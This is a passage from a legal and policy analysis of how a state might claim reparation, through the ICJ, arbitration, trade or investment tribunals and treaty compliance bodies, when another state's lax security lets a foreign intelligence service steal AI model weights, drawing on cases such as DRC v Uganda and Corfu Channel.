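The court awarded Congo $325 million, in one sum for each of three heads of damage.

| Head of damage | Congo claimed at least | Court awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | $4,350.4 million | $225 million |
| Property | $240.0 million | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1,043.6 million | $60 million |
| The wider economy | $5,714.0 million | Nothing |
| Total | $11,348.0 million | $325 million |

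The case note *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda* describes the award as substantially lower than the claim. The Court awarded the DRC less than 3 per cent of the amount it had claimed.

Congo's claim for 180,000 civilian deaths helps explain the gap. Congo began with a survey estimate of 3.9 million deaths above the peacetime rate, which it rounded up to 4 million. It divided this by ten as a precaution and attributed 45 per cent of the result to Uganda. The court replied that such surveys could not identify the deaths that Uganda's unlawful acts had caused. Congo said the 45 per cent matched the share of its territory under Ugandan influence, but the court found no basis for the figure in law or in fact.

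Poor evidence of the amount did not defeat the whole claim, though. Where the evidence leaves no doubt that a wrongful act caused a real injury but does not allow a precise valuation, the court may exceptionally award a global sum within the range the evidence suggests. Like other bodies that had dealt with mass claims, the court accepted weaker proof and lowered its award in return. It ordered Uganda to pay five annual instalments of $65 million, the last due in September 2026, with 6 per cent interest on late payments.

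### What other claimants have received

The sums in earlier cases vary enormously.

| Case | Claimed | Awarded or agreed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter*, damage in 1932–1937 | About $2 million | $78,000 (1938) | In full, with interest |
| *Corfu Channel* | £843,947 | £843,947 (1949) | $2 million in 1996 |
| Cosmos 954 satellite | C$6.04 million | C$3 million (1981) | C$3 million |
| UN Compensation Commission | $352.5 billion | $52.4 billion | In full by January 2022 |
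| *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* | About $6.7 million | $378,891 (2018) | In full, within five weeks |

Britain had the most success in proving its loss. Its claim consisted of £700,087 to replace one destroyer, £93,812 to repair another, and £50,048 for pensions, medical treatment and similar costs. But Albania did not agree to settle until 1992 and paid only in 1996, under a deal in which Britain released Albanian gold that the Nazis had looted. Britain received less than the original 1949 award, which was worth about $2.4 million at the exchange rate of the time.

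In *Trail Smelter*, the tribunal compensated American landowners mainly for the estimated loss in their land's value caused by the fumes. It refused to compensate local businesses that had lost trade because their customers were poorer, finding that damage too indirect, remote and uncertain to assess. Canada had already agreed to pay a separate $350,000 for damage before 1932.

The UN Compensation Commission is the only body in the table that awarded billions. The Security Council created it after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and funded it from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. It could do this because Iraq had lost a war and the Council controlled its oil exports. No one is likely to have similar power over a state that hosts a leading AI laboratory.

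### Testing B's three losses

B's strongest claim is for $400 million in repairs. Even if the laboratory's logs show that C entered through the two weaknesses identified in the audit report, B must also show that the criminals used the stolen model. That may be difficult if a freely available model could have written the same malicious code. If B can show it, the loss is easy to assess from the invoices.

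B would still be unable to recover some of its costs. In the *M/V "Saiga"* case (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to compensate for the time officials had spent on a ship's unlawful detention, because such matters were part of their normal work. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, which concerned damage to a wetland, the ICJ similarly said that officials' salaries count only when the expense is temporary and extraordinary. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up after the Cosmos 954 crash but claimed only the additional costs of about C$6 million, apparently because it anticipated this problem. B could therefore claim for the outside contractors who rebuilt its hospital systems but not for the ordinary pay of the civil servants who supervised them. If it bought better systems than it had before, it should expect to pay for the improvement itself.

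Recovery of the $1.1 billion in precautions is more doubtful. The International Law Commission accepts that a state may recover expenses it reasonably incurred to mitigate damage, and it cites payments for the cost of preventing pollution. The ICJ's treatment of Costa Rica's expenses suggests that a tribunal would exclude spending on general security. Costa Rica recovered the cost of a dyke it built to close off an unlawful Nicaraguan channel, but not the cost of equipping police posts, because their purpose was to make the border area safer in general.

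Suppose B spent $200 million on blocking attack methods that investigators had traced to the stolen model, and $900 million on replacing old government networks. The $200 million resembles the dyke, and B has a reasonable claim to it. The $900 million looks more like the police posts, because B would have needed modern networks sooner or later. A plan from before the theft that scheduled the replacement for much later would help B, since it could then argue that the theft forced it to spend the money early. Even so, B could recover only the cost of spending it early, not the whole $900 million.

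B's claim of $20 billion for its lost strategic lead would almost certainly fail. The closest comparison is Congo's claim of $5.7 billion for damage to its economy, which relied on an econometric model. The court held that an unbroken chain of events from the invasion to the loss was not enough, and that Congo had not provided a basis for even a rough estimate. It left open whether international law compensates such damage. B's claim has the same weaknesses, and rivals might have closed the gap within a year without ever seeing the stolen model.

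It is also hard to say what B lost that it had a right to. International tribunals award future profits mainly when a contract or a long record of earnings makes them reasonably certain. In *Oscar Chinn* (1934), the ICJ's predecessor did not treat a monopoly as an acquired right, and a technological lead is less secure than a monopoly. B would have a stronger claim for particular lost contracts. If a company in B had a signed contract to supply an AI service and the customer cancelled because it could get the stolen model for free, B might claim the lost profit on the company's behalf.

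On these assumptions, B's realistic claim is at most $600 million.

If the developer is a company from B that kept its weights in A's data centre, someone has to value the weights themselves. The cost of training is a poor measure because the developer still has its model and, unlike Britain with its destroyer, doesn't need a replacement. A fall in income is a better measure. A panel of the UN Compensation Commission used it to compensate businesses whose trade had declined, although they kept operating and their physical property was untouched. However, tribunals prefer past performance to forecasts, so a developer with several years of sales would have a stronger claim than one whose model had not yet gone on the market.

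### Full liability or a share

A cannot insist that B seek compensation from C instead, but it might argue that it should pay only a small fraction of B's loss because it neither stole the model nor attacked anyone.

The International Law Commission gives this argument very little support. Its commentary to Article 31 says that international practice does not reduce reparation because another cause contributed to the same damage, except where the claimant was at fault. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania owed Britain the whole sum. In *Zafiro*, the crew of an American naval supply ship and unidentified others looted property in the Philippines. The tribunal held the United States liable for the whole loss because nobody could separate the shares, though it refused to add interest. A could subtract part of the loss only by showing that it was unrelated to the theft, such as damage from an attack by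 criminals using passwords bought elsewhere.

The 2022 judgment is a little more favourable to A. The International Court of Justice observed that one actor must sometimes pay for the whole damage, and that in other situations a court should divide responsibility among the actors. It gave no general test for telling these situations apart.

All this assumes that A's failure was a cause of the loss. If C would have obtained the model anyway, there may be no causal link and A may owe nothing. Suppose experts conclude that repairing the two weaknesses would have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing the theft. A tribunal that followed the Bosnian case would award B nothing. A tribunal that weighted the award by probability would award 30 per cent of $400 million, or $120 million. If the chance had been 90 per cent, the first tribunal would probably award the full $400 million, because full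 liability applies once causation is sufficiently certain. The second would probably award $360 million. The ICJ has not said what percentage counts as sufficient.

The commentary therefore clearly supports full liability and offers no support for probability-weighted awards. The court's rejection of Congo's 45 per cent figure does not settle whether it would allow such awards, because that figure measured territory, not the likelihood of causation. Global sums do not help B much either, because the court uses them when it is sure that there was an injury and unsure only of its size.

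A treaty could nevertheless adopt probability weighting. The UNIDROIT Principles, a non-binding set of rules for international commercial contracts, already allow compensation for a lost chance in proportion to its probability. Probability weighting would give A a reason to fix the weaknesses even when it expects C to find another way in. But the 30 per cent would be little more than a guess, and each side would hire experts to defend a different figure.

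### What a treaty could fix in advance

States may agree to replace the general rules on the consequences of a breach with their own. For a weight-security treaty, the most useful change would be to remove the need to establish what C would have done.

The 1972 Space Liability Convention offers one model. A state that launches an object into space is liable for the damage it does on the ground, even if no one was careless. If objects from two states collide and damage a third state, the victim may recover the full sum from either, and the two states divide the compensation according to fault. Under a similar clause for weights, B would have to prove that the model came from A's laboratory and that its misuse caused the damage, but not that A was negligent or that better security would have prevented the theft. Any such treaty should exclude claims by the thief, because otherwise C could steal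 a model and then claim compensation from A for the resulting damage.

The Space Liability Convention's record is modest. Canada relied on it after Cosmos 954 crashed but settled for about half of its claim. Strict liability is also easier to justify for satellites, because the launching state chose to launch. A government that had followed every security rule would find it much harder to accept having to pay for a hostile intelligence service's crime.

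A cap on liability might make strict liability more acceptable. The nuclear liability treaties make a plant's operator liable regardless of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. Under the 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention, a state may limit the operator's liability, generally to no less than 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. That is roughly $400 million, about what B spent on repairs. The original 1963 convention also covers accidents with stolen nuclear material, for up to twenty years after the theft. A cap for AI developers would need a similar time limit, because a copy of the weights does not decay and the developer could otherwise remain liable indefinitely.

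Parties could instead fix a charge for the breach itself. If a host state had to pay $100,000 a day for each audit finding still open after the deadline, two findings left open for 100 days past the deadline would cost it $20 million. Nobody would have to prove causation. The drafters would have to say who receives the money, because there might not yet be a victim.

Insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect the laboratory, but they are wary of this risk. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A compensation fund may be more practical. The international oil pollution funds collect contributions from companies that receive oil by sea and compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's liability does not cover the full loss. Ten host states could raise $500 million a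 year for a similar fund by each collecting $50 million from their developers. The fund could pay for B's repairs while it sought reimbursement from A or C.

### The risk that states will hide thefts

The most serious objection to all of these schemes is that they give a host state a reason to hide a theft. Early warning may be worth more to B than compensation, because B can only block the stolen model's methods of attack once it knows about the theft. But if A's report could lead to a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars, officials in A will be tempted to wait to see whether anyone else notices. Auditors would face the same pressure, because their findings could become evidence against their own government.

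Governments appear to have recognised this problem after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not acknowledge until radiation had set off alarms in Sweden. Within five months, states had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that did not cover liability. Leaving liability out probably helped them agree quickly, but it also meant that the convention provided no compensation.

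Liability clauses can also keep states out of a treaty. Governments adopted a liability protocol to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1999, but two decades later it had not entered into force because too few had ratified it. The states with the most valuable models would have the most to pay under a weight-security treaty, and the treaty would achieve little without them. If the drafters lowered the liability cap to attract these states, a large developer might accept the payment as a business expense and leave its security weaknesses unfixed.

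A treaty could reduce A's incentive to hide a theft by limiting its liability if it reports promptly. For example, the treaty might limit liability to $100 million if A reported the theft within 72 hours of discovering it, and remove the limit if A concealed it. A would then weigh the certain liability from reporting against the chance that someone would find out, which may be small because C has no reason to announce what it took. The clause would therefore work best alongside protection for laboratory employees who report a theft when their government has not.

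## Courts and arbitral tribunals

A state harmed by the theft of model weights may have a sound claim against the state that failed to secure them, but no court that can hear it. The injured state's own courts would normally dismiss the case, because a state has immunity in foreign courts for acts of government, and failing to regulate a laboratory is such an act. International courts can hear a case against a state only if that state consents. It could consent before or after a theft, but the United States and China have largely avoided consenting in advance.

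The most obvious forum is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the court's Statute, but that does not mean they have consented to the court hearing any particular case.

### Consent to the International Court of Justice

*The International Court of Justice* (Bonini, 2026) lists the three usual bases of the court's jurisdiction: a special agreement, a compromissory clause and an optional declaration.

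In a special agreement, two states jointly send an existing dispute to the court, as Burkina Faso and Niger did with part of their border. Governments tend to do this when both want the matter settled and could accept losing. A would probably refuse, because it would know that it had ignored two audit findings. B could still file a case and invite A to accept it, but the case would go no further unless A agreed. Mali tried this in September 2025, alleging that Algerian forces had destroyed one of its drones. The court passed the application to Algeria but did not enter it on its list of cases, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). France accepted such an invitation from Djibouti in 2006, but that dispute was about cooperation in a criminal investigation, and much less was at stake than in a case about a leading AI laboratory.

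A compromissory clause in a treaty sends disputes about that treaty to a named court or tribunal. More than 300 treaties give the ICJ jurisdiction, according to a United Nations budget document of April 2025. Many such clauses require the parties to negotiate first. In 2011 the court dismissed Georgia's case against Russia under the convention on racial discrimination because Georgia had not first tried to negotiate on that subject. The drafters of a weight-security treaty could avoid disputes over whether B has negotiated enough by letting B sue after a fixed period, for instance sixty days from its first letter, even if the two governments are still talking. The clause would cover only breaches of the treaty, so B could not use it to add a claim under customary law.

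The United States and China have often refused to accept treaty clauses that give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes. Each joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation against the court's jurisdiction, and in 1999 the court removed Yugoslavia's case against the United States from its list for that reason. The United States has also withdrawn from clauses it once accepted. In 2005, a year after losing *Avena* to Mexico, it withdrew from the protocol under which Mexico had sued. A weight-security treaty could prohibit reservations to its disputes clause and provide that a party's withdrawal does not affect claims over earlier thefts, but those terms might keep both countries from joining.

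### Optional declarations

A state may also declare in advance that it accepts the court's jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that has done the same. If both states have made such declarations, B could sue without a disputes clause in a treaty, and could rely on customary law. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counts 75 states with such declarations after Iceland deposited its own on 26 February 2026. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists a declaration in force from only one permanent member of the Security Council.

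| Permanent member | Optional declaration |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force, with wide exceptions |
| France | Ended in January 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests |
| United States | Notice of termination in October 1985, during Nicaragua's case |
| China | None; in 1972 the People's Republic disowned the one that the Nationalist government had made in 1946 |
| Russia | None, and the Soviet Union never made one |

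Of the ten governments that first signed the San Francisco Declaration, only Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom have declarations in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A defendant may rely on the exceptions in the claimant's declaration as well as those in its own. The British declaration, published by the Court as *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members. That rules out Australia and India, so Japan is the only one of the other nine signatories that could sue Britain on this basis.

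Even Japan might be unable to sue Britain at the International Court of Justice. A claimant must give Britain at least six months' written notice, and Britain could use that time to exclude every dispute about AI, because it may add exceptions at any moment with immediate effect. Canada adopted a similar notice requirement in 2023, and Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, argues that Canada's combined reservations amount to an effective withdrawal. Such conditions make declarations accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction weaker evidence of support for the court than governments suggest. For example, Langrish, in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*, told the UN General Assembly in October 2025 that Britain's acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction demonstrated its support.

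Britain has already narrowed its declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in response to a case. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued it for failing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. The judges split eight to eight in *Obligations Concerning Negotiations Relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), and the president's casting vote ended the case on the ground that the two states had no legal dispute when it began. Less than five months later, Duncan, then a foreign office minister, announced the new declaration in *International Court of Justice* (2017). It excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented and are parties to the case. Duncan said that Britain's conduct on disarmament could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation", according to Inside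 Story. A government that hosts an AI laboratory could easily make the same argument about its own conduct in a race with rivals.

The Marshall Islands judgment also affects what B should write to A before suing. The court looked for evidence that Britain knew, or must have known, that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of a breach, and found that general statements at international conferences were not enough. B can leave its evidence out of the notice, but must at least state that A has broken a particular duty.

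### When the thief is not in court

Even if A has consented, it may still argue that the court cannot decide the case without C. A would rely on *Monetary Gold* (1954), which concerned the Albanian gold that Britain released in 1996 to settle *Corfu Channel*. Italy claimed the gold as compensation because Albania had nationalised a largely Italian-owned bank. To give Italy the gold, the court would first have had to decide that Albania had wronged Italy. It refused to rule because Albania was not a party and Albania's legal interests would have been the very subject of the decision.

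The International Court of Justice will not decide a case if it must first rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal sued Australia for making a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. The court declined to decide the case because it would first have had to decide whether Indonesia was lawfully in the territory. But the court let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate lands on the island, although Britain and New Zealand had administered it with Australia. A ruling against Australia might have suggested that the other two were also at fault, but the court did not have to rule on their conduct first.

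*Monetary Gold* arguably applies to the theft. If the treaty obliged A to prevent "unlawful acquisition by another state", B could win only if the court found that C had acted unlawfully, which would mean judging C in its absence. The same would be true if B accused A of deliberately helping C, because a state is responsible for assisting another only if the assisted act is itself wrongful.

On the facts of the hypothetical case, the better answer is that B's claim can go ahead. B alleges that A left two audit findings open after the deadline, which would be a breach regardless of who the thief was or whether espionage is lawful. To get compensation, B must also prove that an intruder used those weaknesses. The court might need to find that the intruder was C's service, but finding what C did is different from ruling that C broke the law. *Corfu Channel* supports B because the court in that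 case held Albania responsible for failing to warn of the mines without deciding who had laid them.

A treaty could remove most of the doubt by requiring each party to guard against unauthorised copying by anyone. B still could not sue C without C's consent.

### Urgent orders

The court can order provisional measures to protect the disputed rights until it gives judgment. B must show that the court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights B claims are at least plausible, that the measures would protect those rights, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The court settled in *LaGrand* that these orders are binding.

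B would want an order requiring A to preserve the laboratory's security logs and fix the two weaknesses already found. The order on the logs should be easier to get, because a deleted log may be impossible to replace. A could respond to the second request that the weights are already gone, so repairs would no longer protect B. B would reply that the laboratory will soon train another model and store it on a system with the same two weaknesses.

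The court's speed varies with the emergency. In *LaGrand*, it issued its order within a day of Germany's application, but Arizona carried out the execution anyway. When The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 over attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, the court took about ten weeks to order Myanmar to protect the group and preserve evidence. An order issued after ten weeks might still save the logs, but it would come far too late to stop copies of the weights from spreading.

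Myanmar's response gives little reason for confidence in such orders. Rohingya groups and activists said it had made no meaningful attempt to end the persecution, according to CNN's *Myanmar genocide case can go ahead, top UN court rules* (2022). Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the court found Myanmar had not preserved evidence as the order required. Russia also continued its invasion of Ukraine after the court ordered it in March 2022 to suspend military operations.

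### Judgment and evidence

If A objects to jurisdiction, the court will usually decide that point before it considers the claim. The court took until July 2022 to reject Myanmar's objections, and it ruled on the merits on 19 November 2026, seven years after The Gambia filed. It held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It also held Myanmar responsible for failing to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its forces, which is closer to B's complaint against A.

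The World Court's judgment against Myanmar would help D, the uninjured treaty party. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the court allowed The Gambia to seek reparation on behalf of the Rohingya victims, although The Gambia had no direct connection with the crimes. The International Law Commission was unsure about such claims in 2001, but the court now supports them, at least under the Genocide Convention.

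The judgment is less encouraging for a claimant that wants money. The court set no amount, and Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and propose compensation for what restitution can't repair. If B sued in January 2027 and its case moved at the same pace, it would get a judgment in early 2034 and might not know the amount of compensation until 2036, when the stolen model would be many generations out of date. South Africa's genocide case against Israel is no faster. It began in December 2023, and the Mail & Guardian reports that Israel's last written pleading is due in May 2029.

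Secret evidence would make a case about stolen weights particularly hard to litigate. B may know of the audit findings only from its spies, and A's best defence may be in classified files. The court can hold hearings in private, but each party sees what the other submits, so B cannot show its intelligence to the judges while hiding it from A. The judges may ask for a document and formally note a refusal, but they cannot force a government to hand it over. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the court drew no conclusion against it. In the Bosnian genocide case, the court declined to ask Serbia for unredacted minutes of its Supreme Defence Council. B would therefore do best with evidence it can safely disclose, such as a security company's forensic report or testimony from a former employee of the laboratory.

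### What happens when a major power loses

Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges each member to comply with the judgment of the International Court of Justice in any case to which it is a party. If a state does not comply, the other party may turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures. The Council has never ordered measures to enforce one of the court's judgments. A permanent member can veto such measures even when it is the state that has refused to comply, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes under Article 94.

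The United States used its Security Council veto to block a call for compliance with the judgment against it in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude disputes with Central American states from its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, but the court held that the declaration required six months' notice. The United States then withdrew from the proceedings. In June 1986 the court held that the United States had broken international law and owed reparation. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution in October 1986, with eleven members in favour and three abstaining. Nicaragua dropped its compensation claim in 1991, under a government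 on better terms with Washington, before the court had fixed an amount.

China refused to take part when the Philippines began arbitration against it in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea, and China called the award null and void. Later that year China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, from which it had barred them, but this followed a friendly visit to Beijing by the new Philippine president. Chinese coastguard ships have since used water cannon against Philippine vessels there.

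The *Arctic Sunrise* case ended better for the claimant, the Netherlands. In 2013 Russia seized the Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship after a protest at an oil platform and detained the 30 people on board. The Netherlands began arbitration, which Russia boycotted. About a month after a Dutch request, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on board in return for a financial guarantee. Russia ignored the deadline but freed the detainees under an amnesty around the end of the year and released the ship in 2014. The arbitrators held Russia responsible in 2015 and awarded damages in 2017. In 2019 Russia settled for about half the award.

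It is hard to tell how much the rulings contributed, because Russia presented the amnesty as its own decision. But the award gave the Dutch government a definite sum to negotiate over, which Nicaragua never had. Russia also uses international courts when they suit it. For example, it has appealed to the ICJ against the UN aviation council's decision on the downing of flight MH17.

### The wider record of compliance

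Most states that lose comply, at least in large part. Constanze Schulte's *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) covers the court's history up to that time. It finds a generally good record of compliance with final judgments, with few cases of open defiance, but a much poorer record for provisional measures. Aloysius Llamzon concluded in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2007 that states had substantially, if imperfectly, complied with almost all of the court's recent decisions.

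Some of the losing governments gave up valuable territory. Libya and Chad had fought over the Aouzou Strip for years, but Libya withdrew within four months of the 1994 judgment that gave the strip to Chad. Nigeria at first rejected the 2002 judgment that gave the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, but withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover two years later.

These results probably overstate how well the court would handle disputes about weights. States that expect to ignore a judgment can often avoid consenting to the case, which keeps them out of the figures. Libya and Chad, for example, had agreed to send their dispute to the court. A border ruling also gives both neighbours a settled line, while a ruling on A's laboratory would only burden A. The two studies are about twenty years old, and some observers think conditions have worsened since. The Oxford scholar Janina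 Dill told the Associated Press in April 2026 that "powerful states have thrown out the rule book", in a report carried by Newsday.

Japan's response to *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) may be the best guide to how a rich democracy would react to losing a case over its AI laboratories. The court rejected Japan's claim that its whaling programme was for scientific research. Japan cancelled the programme's permits and killed no whales in the Antarctic that season. In October 2015 it replaced its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction with one that excluded disputes about living resources of the sea, and it soon resumed whaling under a new programme. A state in A's position might similarly fix the two weaknesses and pay some compensation, then act to prevent lawsuits over future thefts.

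Compliance will also depend on what the court orders. B's realistic claim of at most $600 million is small compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing, so A could pay it without much difficulty. A would be far more likely to refuse an order to open the laboratory to foreign inspectors.

### Advisory opinions

If A has not consented to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, states that support B could seek an advisory opinion through the UN. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly or the Security Council may request an opinion on any legal question. Other UN bodies may do so within their own field if the General Assembly authorises them, as the International Labour Organization recently did on the right to strike. No state can veto a request in the General Assembly. A council created by a new AI treaty could not request an opinion on its own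 authority, so its members would need the Assembly's help unless they made the council part of the UN system.

The wording of a request for an advisory opinion would affect whether the International Court of Justice answers it. In 1923 the court's predecessor refused to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia because Russia had not consented. The present court is more willing to answer, but says it may decline if its opinion would in effect settle a dispute between two states without the consent of one of them. Asking whether a particular state broke the law would invite that objection. The General Assembly could more safely ask what duties states have to prevent the theft of AI models that could cause serious harm abroad. An answer would help to settle whether a customary duty exists.

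An advisory opinion takes less time than most contested cases, but the process is still slow. The climate opinion arrived a little more than two years after the request, and 91 states and other entities submitted statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. An advisory opinion would award B nothing and would not bind A. The court might also find no duty to secure model weights, or one that required very little, and host states would cite that opinion for decades.

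Governments have responded very differently to past advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the court's climate opinion, as ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263* reports. In 2019 the court advised Britain to end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Britain initially dismissed the opinion, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty to Mauritius. In July 2024 the court advised that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end. The advocacy group Diakonia complained in *Two Years On* (2026) that the finding had gone unheeded. An opinion on model weights would probably have the most effect if the host state's allies or legislature already wanted tighter security.

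### What an arbitration clause would need

Arbitration lets states choose their judges and write their own procedure, so a treaty that provides for it could avoid some of the problems B would face at the International Court of Justice. It is also common. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administers cases but does not decide them, handled 243 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Foundation's *2024 Annual Report*. But most of these cases involve companies or other private parties, and an arbitration between states about a frontier laboratory would be new.

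The clause must work even if A refuses to cooperate. The peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania after the Second World War provided for commissions to settle disputes. Each side was to appoint one member, and the UN Secretary-General could choose the third if they failed to agree on one. The three governments did not appoint their members, and in 1950 the ICJ advised that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third, because the treaties gave him that power only after both sides had made their own appointments.

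The law of the sea convention avoids this problem. If a state does not appoint its arbitrator in time, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea does so, and the state's absence does not stop the case. The tribunals in the South China Sea and *Arctic Sunrise* cases were formed this way, without China's and Russia's participation. The Philippines had to pay China's share of the tribunal's costs, so a weight-security treaty should provide a fund to cover an absent state's share. Its drafters should also be cautious about security exceptions. The law of the sea convention lets states opt out of binding settlement of disputes about military activities, as China has done. A similar exception in a weight-security treaty could cover almost any dispute over model weights, because almost any frontier model could have a military use.

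The main advantage of arbitration could be confidentiality. The tribunal could send a neutral expert to read the audit reports at the laboratory and report only whether A had left findings open past the deadline. This would keep the weaknesses confidential, and B would not have to reveal how it learned of them. However, B would have to accept evidence it could not check, and the two governments might struggle to agree on an expert whom both would trust inside the laboratory. The tribunal should still publish its conclusion, because D and the other parties have an interest in knowing whether A broke the treaty.

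Judges and diplomats are poorly equipped to decide whether a laboratory's defences were adequate, so the arbitrators would need technical help. In *Trail Smelter*, two scientists assisted the tribunal. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, a neutral engineer decides certain technical differences between India and Pakistan, and arbitrators decide legal disputes. In 2007 a Swiss engineer ruled on a dispute over India's Baglihar dam, and both governments accepted the result, though they have since had serious disputes over the treaty itself. Under a weight-security treaty, a security engineer could decide whether A had closed the two findings, and a tribunal could decide questions of law and compensation.

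Deadlines could shorten the case from years to months. In 2008 the Sudanese government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement agreed to arbitrate the boundaries of the Abyei region and to ask for an award within 90 days of the final hearing. They received the award about a year after signing the agreement. A weights treaty might allow thirty days for appointments and nine months for the award, with a standing emergency arbitrator who could, within 72 hours, order A to preserve its logs.

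An award would be binding, but Article 94 covers only ICJ decisions, so B could not use it to take an unpaid award to the Security Council. This matters little if A is a permanent member or has one as an ally. Getting states to accept an arbitration clause at all would be harder. China in particular has long preferred negotiation to compulsory judgments. In 2025 it led the creation of an International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, whose mediators can propose a settlement but cannot impose one. A treaty that included China might have to start with mediation and reserve arbitration for narrow questions, such as whether A met a deadline.

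### Trade and investment claims

B might also bring a claim at the World Trade Organization. Its intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, requires members to protect trade secrets, which would normally include unpublished weights. But members must mainly let companies act against people who take or use their secrets dishonestly, so the agreement gives B little basis for complaining about weak security at A's laboratory. B would have a stronger claim if C's courts refused to stop local companies from selling the stolen model. C could then invoke the agreement's security exception, which covers action a member considers necessary for its essential security in an international emergency. WTO panels have held that they may review such claims, but the United States insists that they may not. Even if a panel ruled against C, C could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases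 since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. The appeal would leave the dispute unresolved unless C had joined the substitute arrangement that China, the European Union and others use. A successful claimant can normally obtain only a change of conduct or permission to retaliate in trade, not money for past losses.

A developer from B that kept its weights in A's data centre might bring its own claim if an investment treaty between the two states promises investors "full protection and security". Tribunals usually treat this as a duty of due diligence. In *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990), a tribunal held Sri Lanka liable after its forces destroyed a foreign-owned shrimp farm during an operation against rebels, because it had not taken precautions that could have prevented the loss. The developer would argue that A similarly failed to take precautions when it ignored the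 two findings. A would reply that the promise covers only physical attacks, as some tribunals have held, and that C's service copied a file without touching the building. If the developer overcame that objection, it could have a great advantage over B, because the courts of more than 150 states must enforce awards made under the World Bank's convention on investment disputes, although A's embassies and most of its other public property would remain immune from seizure. American companies building in the Gulf may still struggle to find a suitable treaty. The United States has one with Bahrain but apparently none with the United Arab Emirates, so an American developer there might have to hold its investment through a subsidiary in a third country, set up before any dispute arose.

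## Treaty bodies that judge compliance

B may have no court in which to sue A, but the parties to a treaty can have their own committee or council examine whether each of them complies. A accepts that examination when it joins the treaty, so B needs no further consent from A later. This body can also take up the two audit findings while they are still open and before anyone has stolen anything. But its members are usually governments, which tend to vote in their own interests. Most compliance bodies can do little more than offer help, criticise or refer the case elsewhere.

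*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements to draw lessons for AI. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no inspectors and no compliance council. The Soviet Union joined it and still ran a secret weapons programme that employed over 50,000 people. Western intelligence agencies learned the programme's size only after a scientist defected in 1989. A weight-security treaty that relied on each government's own reports could fail in the same way, since a government that ignores an audit finding has little reason to report it.

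Existing bodies differ in who may start a case, who decides it, by what vote and with what result.

| Body | Who may start a case | Who decides, and how | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol committee | Any party, the secretariat, or the state itself | The meeting of all parties, by consensus or, failing that, two-thirds | Suspension of rights under the protocol |
| Paris Agreement committee | The state itself, or the committee when a required document is missing | Its 12 members, by consensus or, failing that, three-quarters | A finding of fact or a recommended action plan |
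| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board | The agency's inspectors, through its director general | 35 governments, by a majority of those voting | A report to the UN Security Council |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Any party | A council of 41 governments, or the conference of all parties, by two-thirds | Suspension of rights, or referral to the Security Council |
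| New START commission | Either party | The United States and Russia, by consensus | An agreed solution |

### Committees that help first

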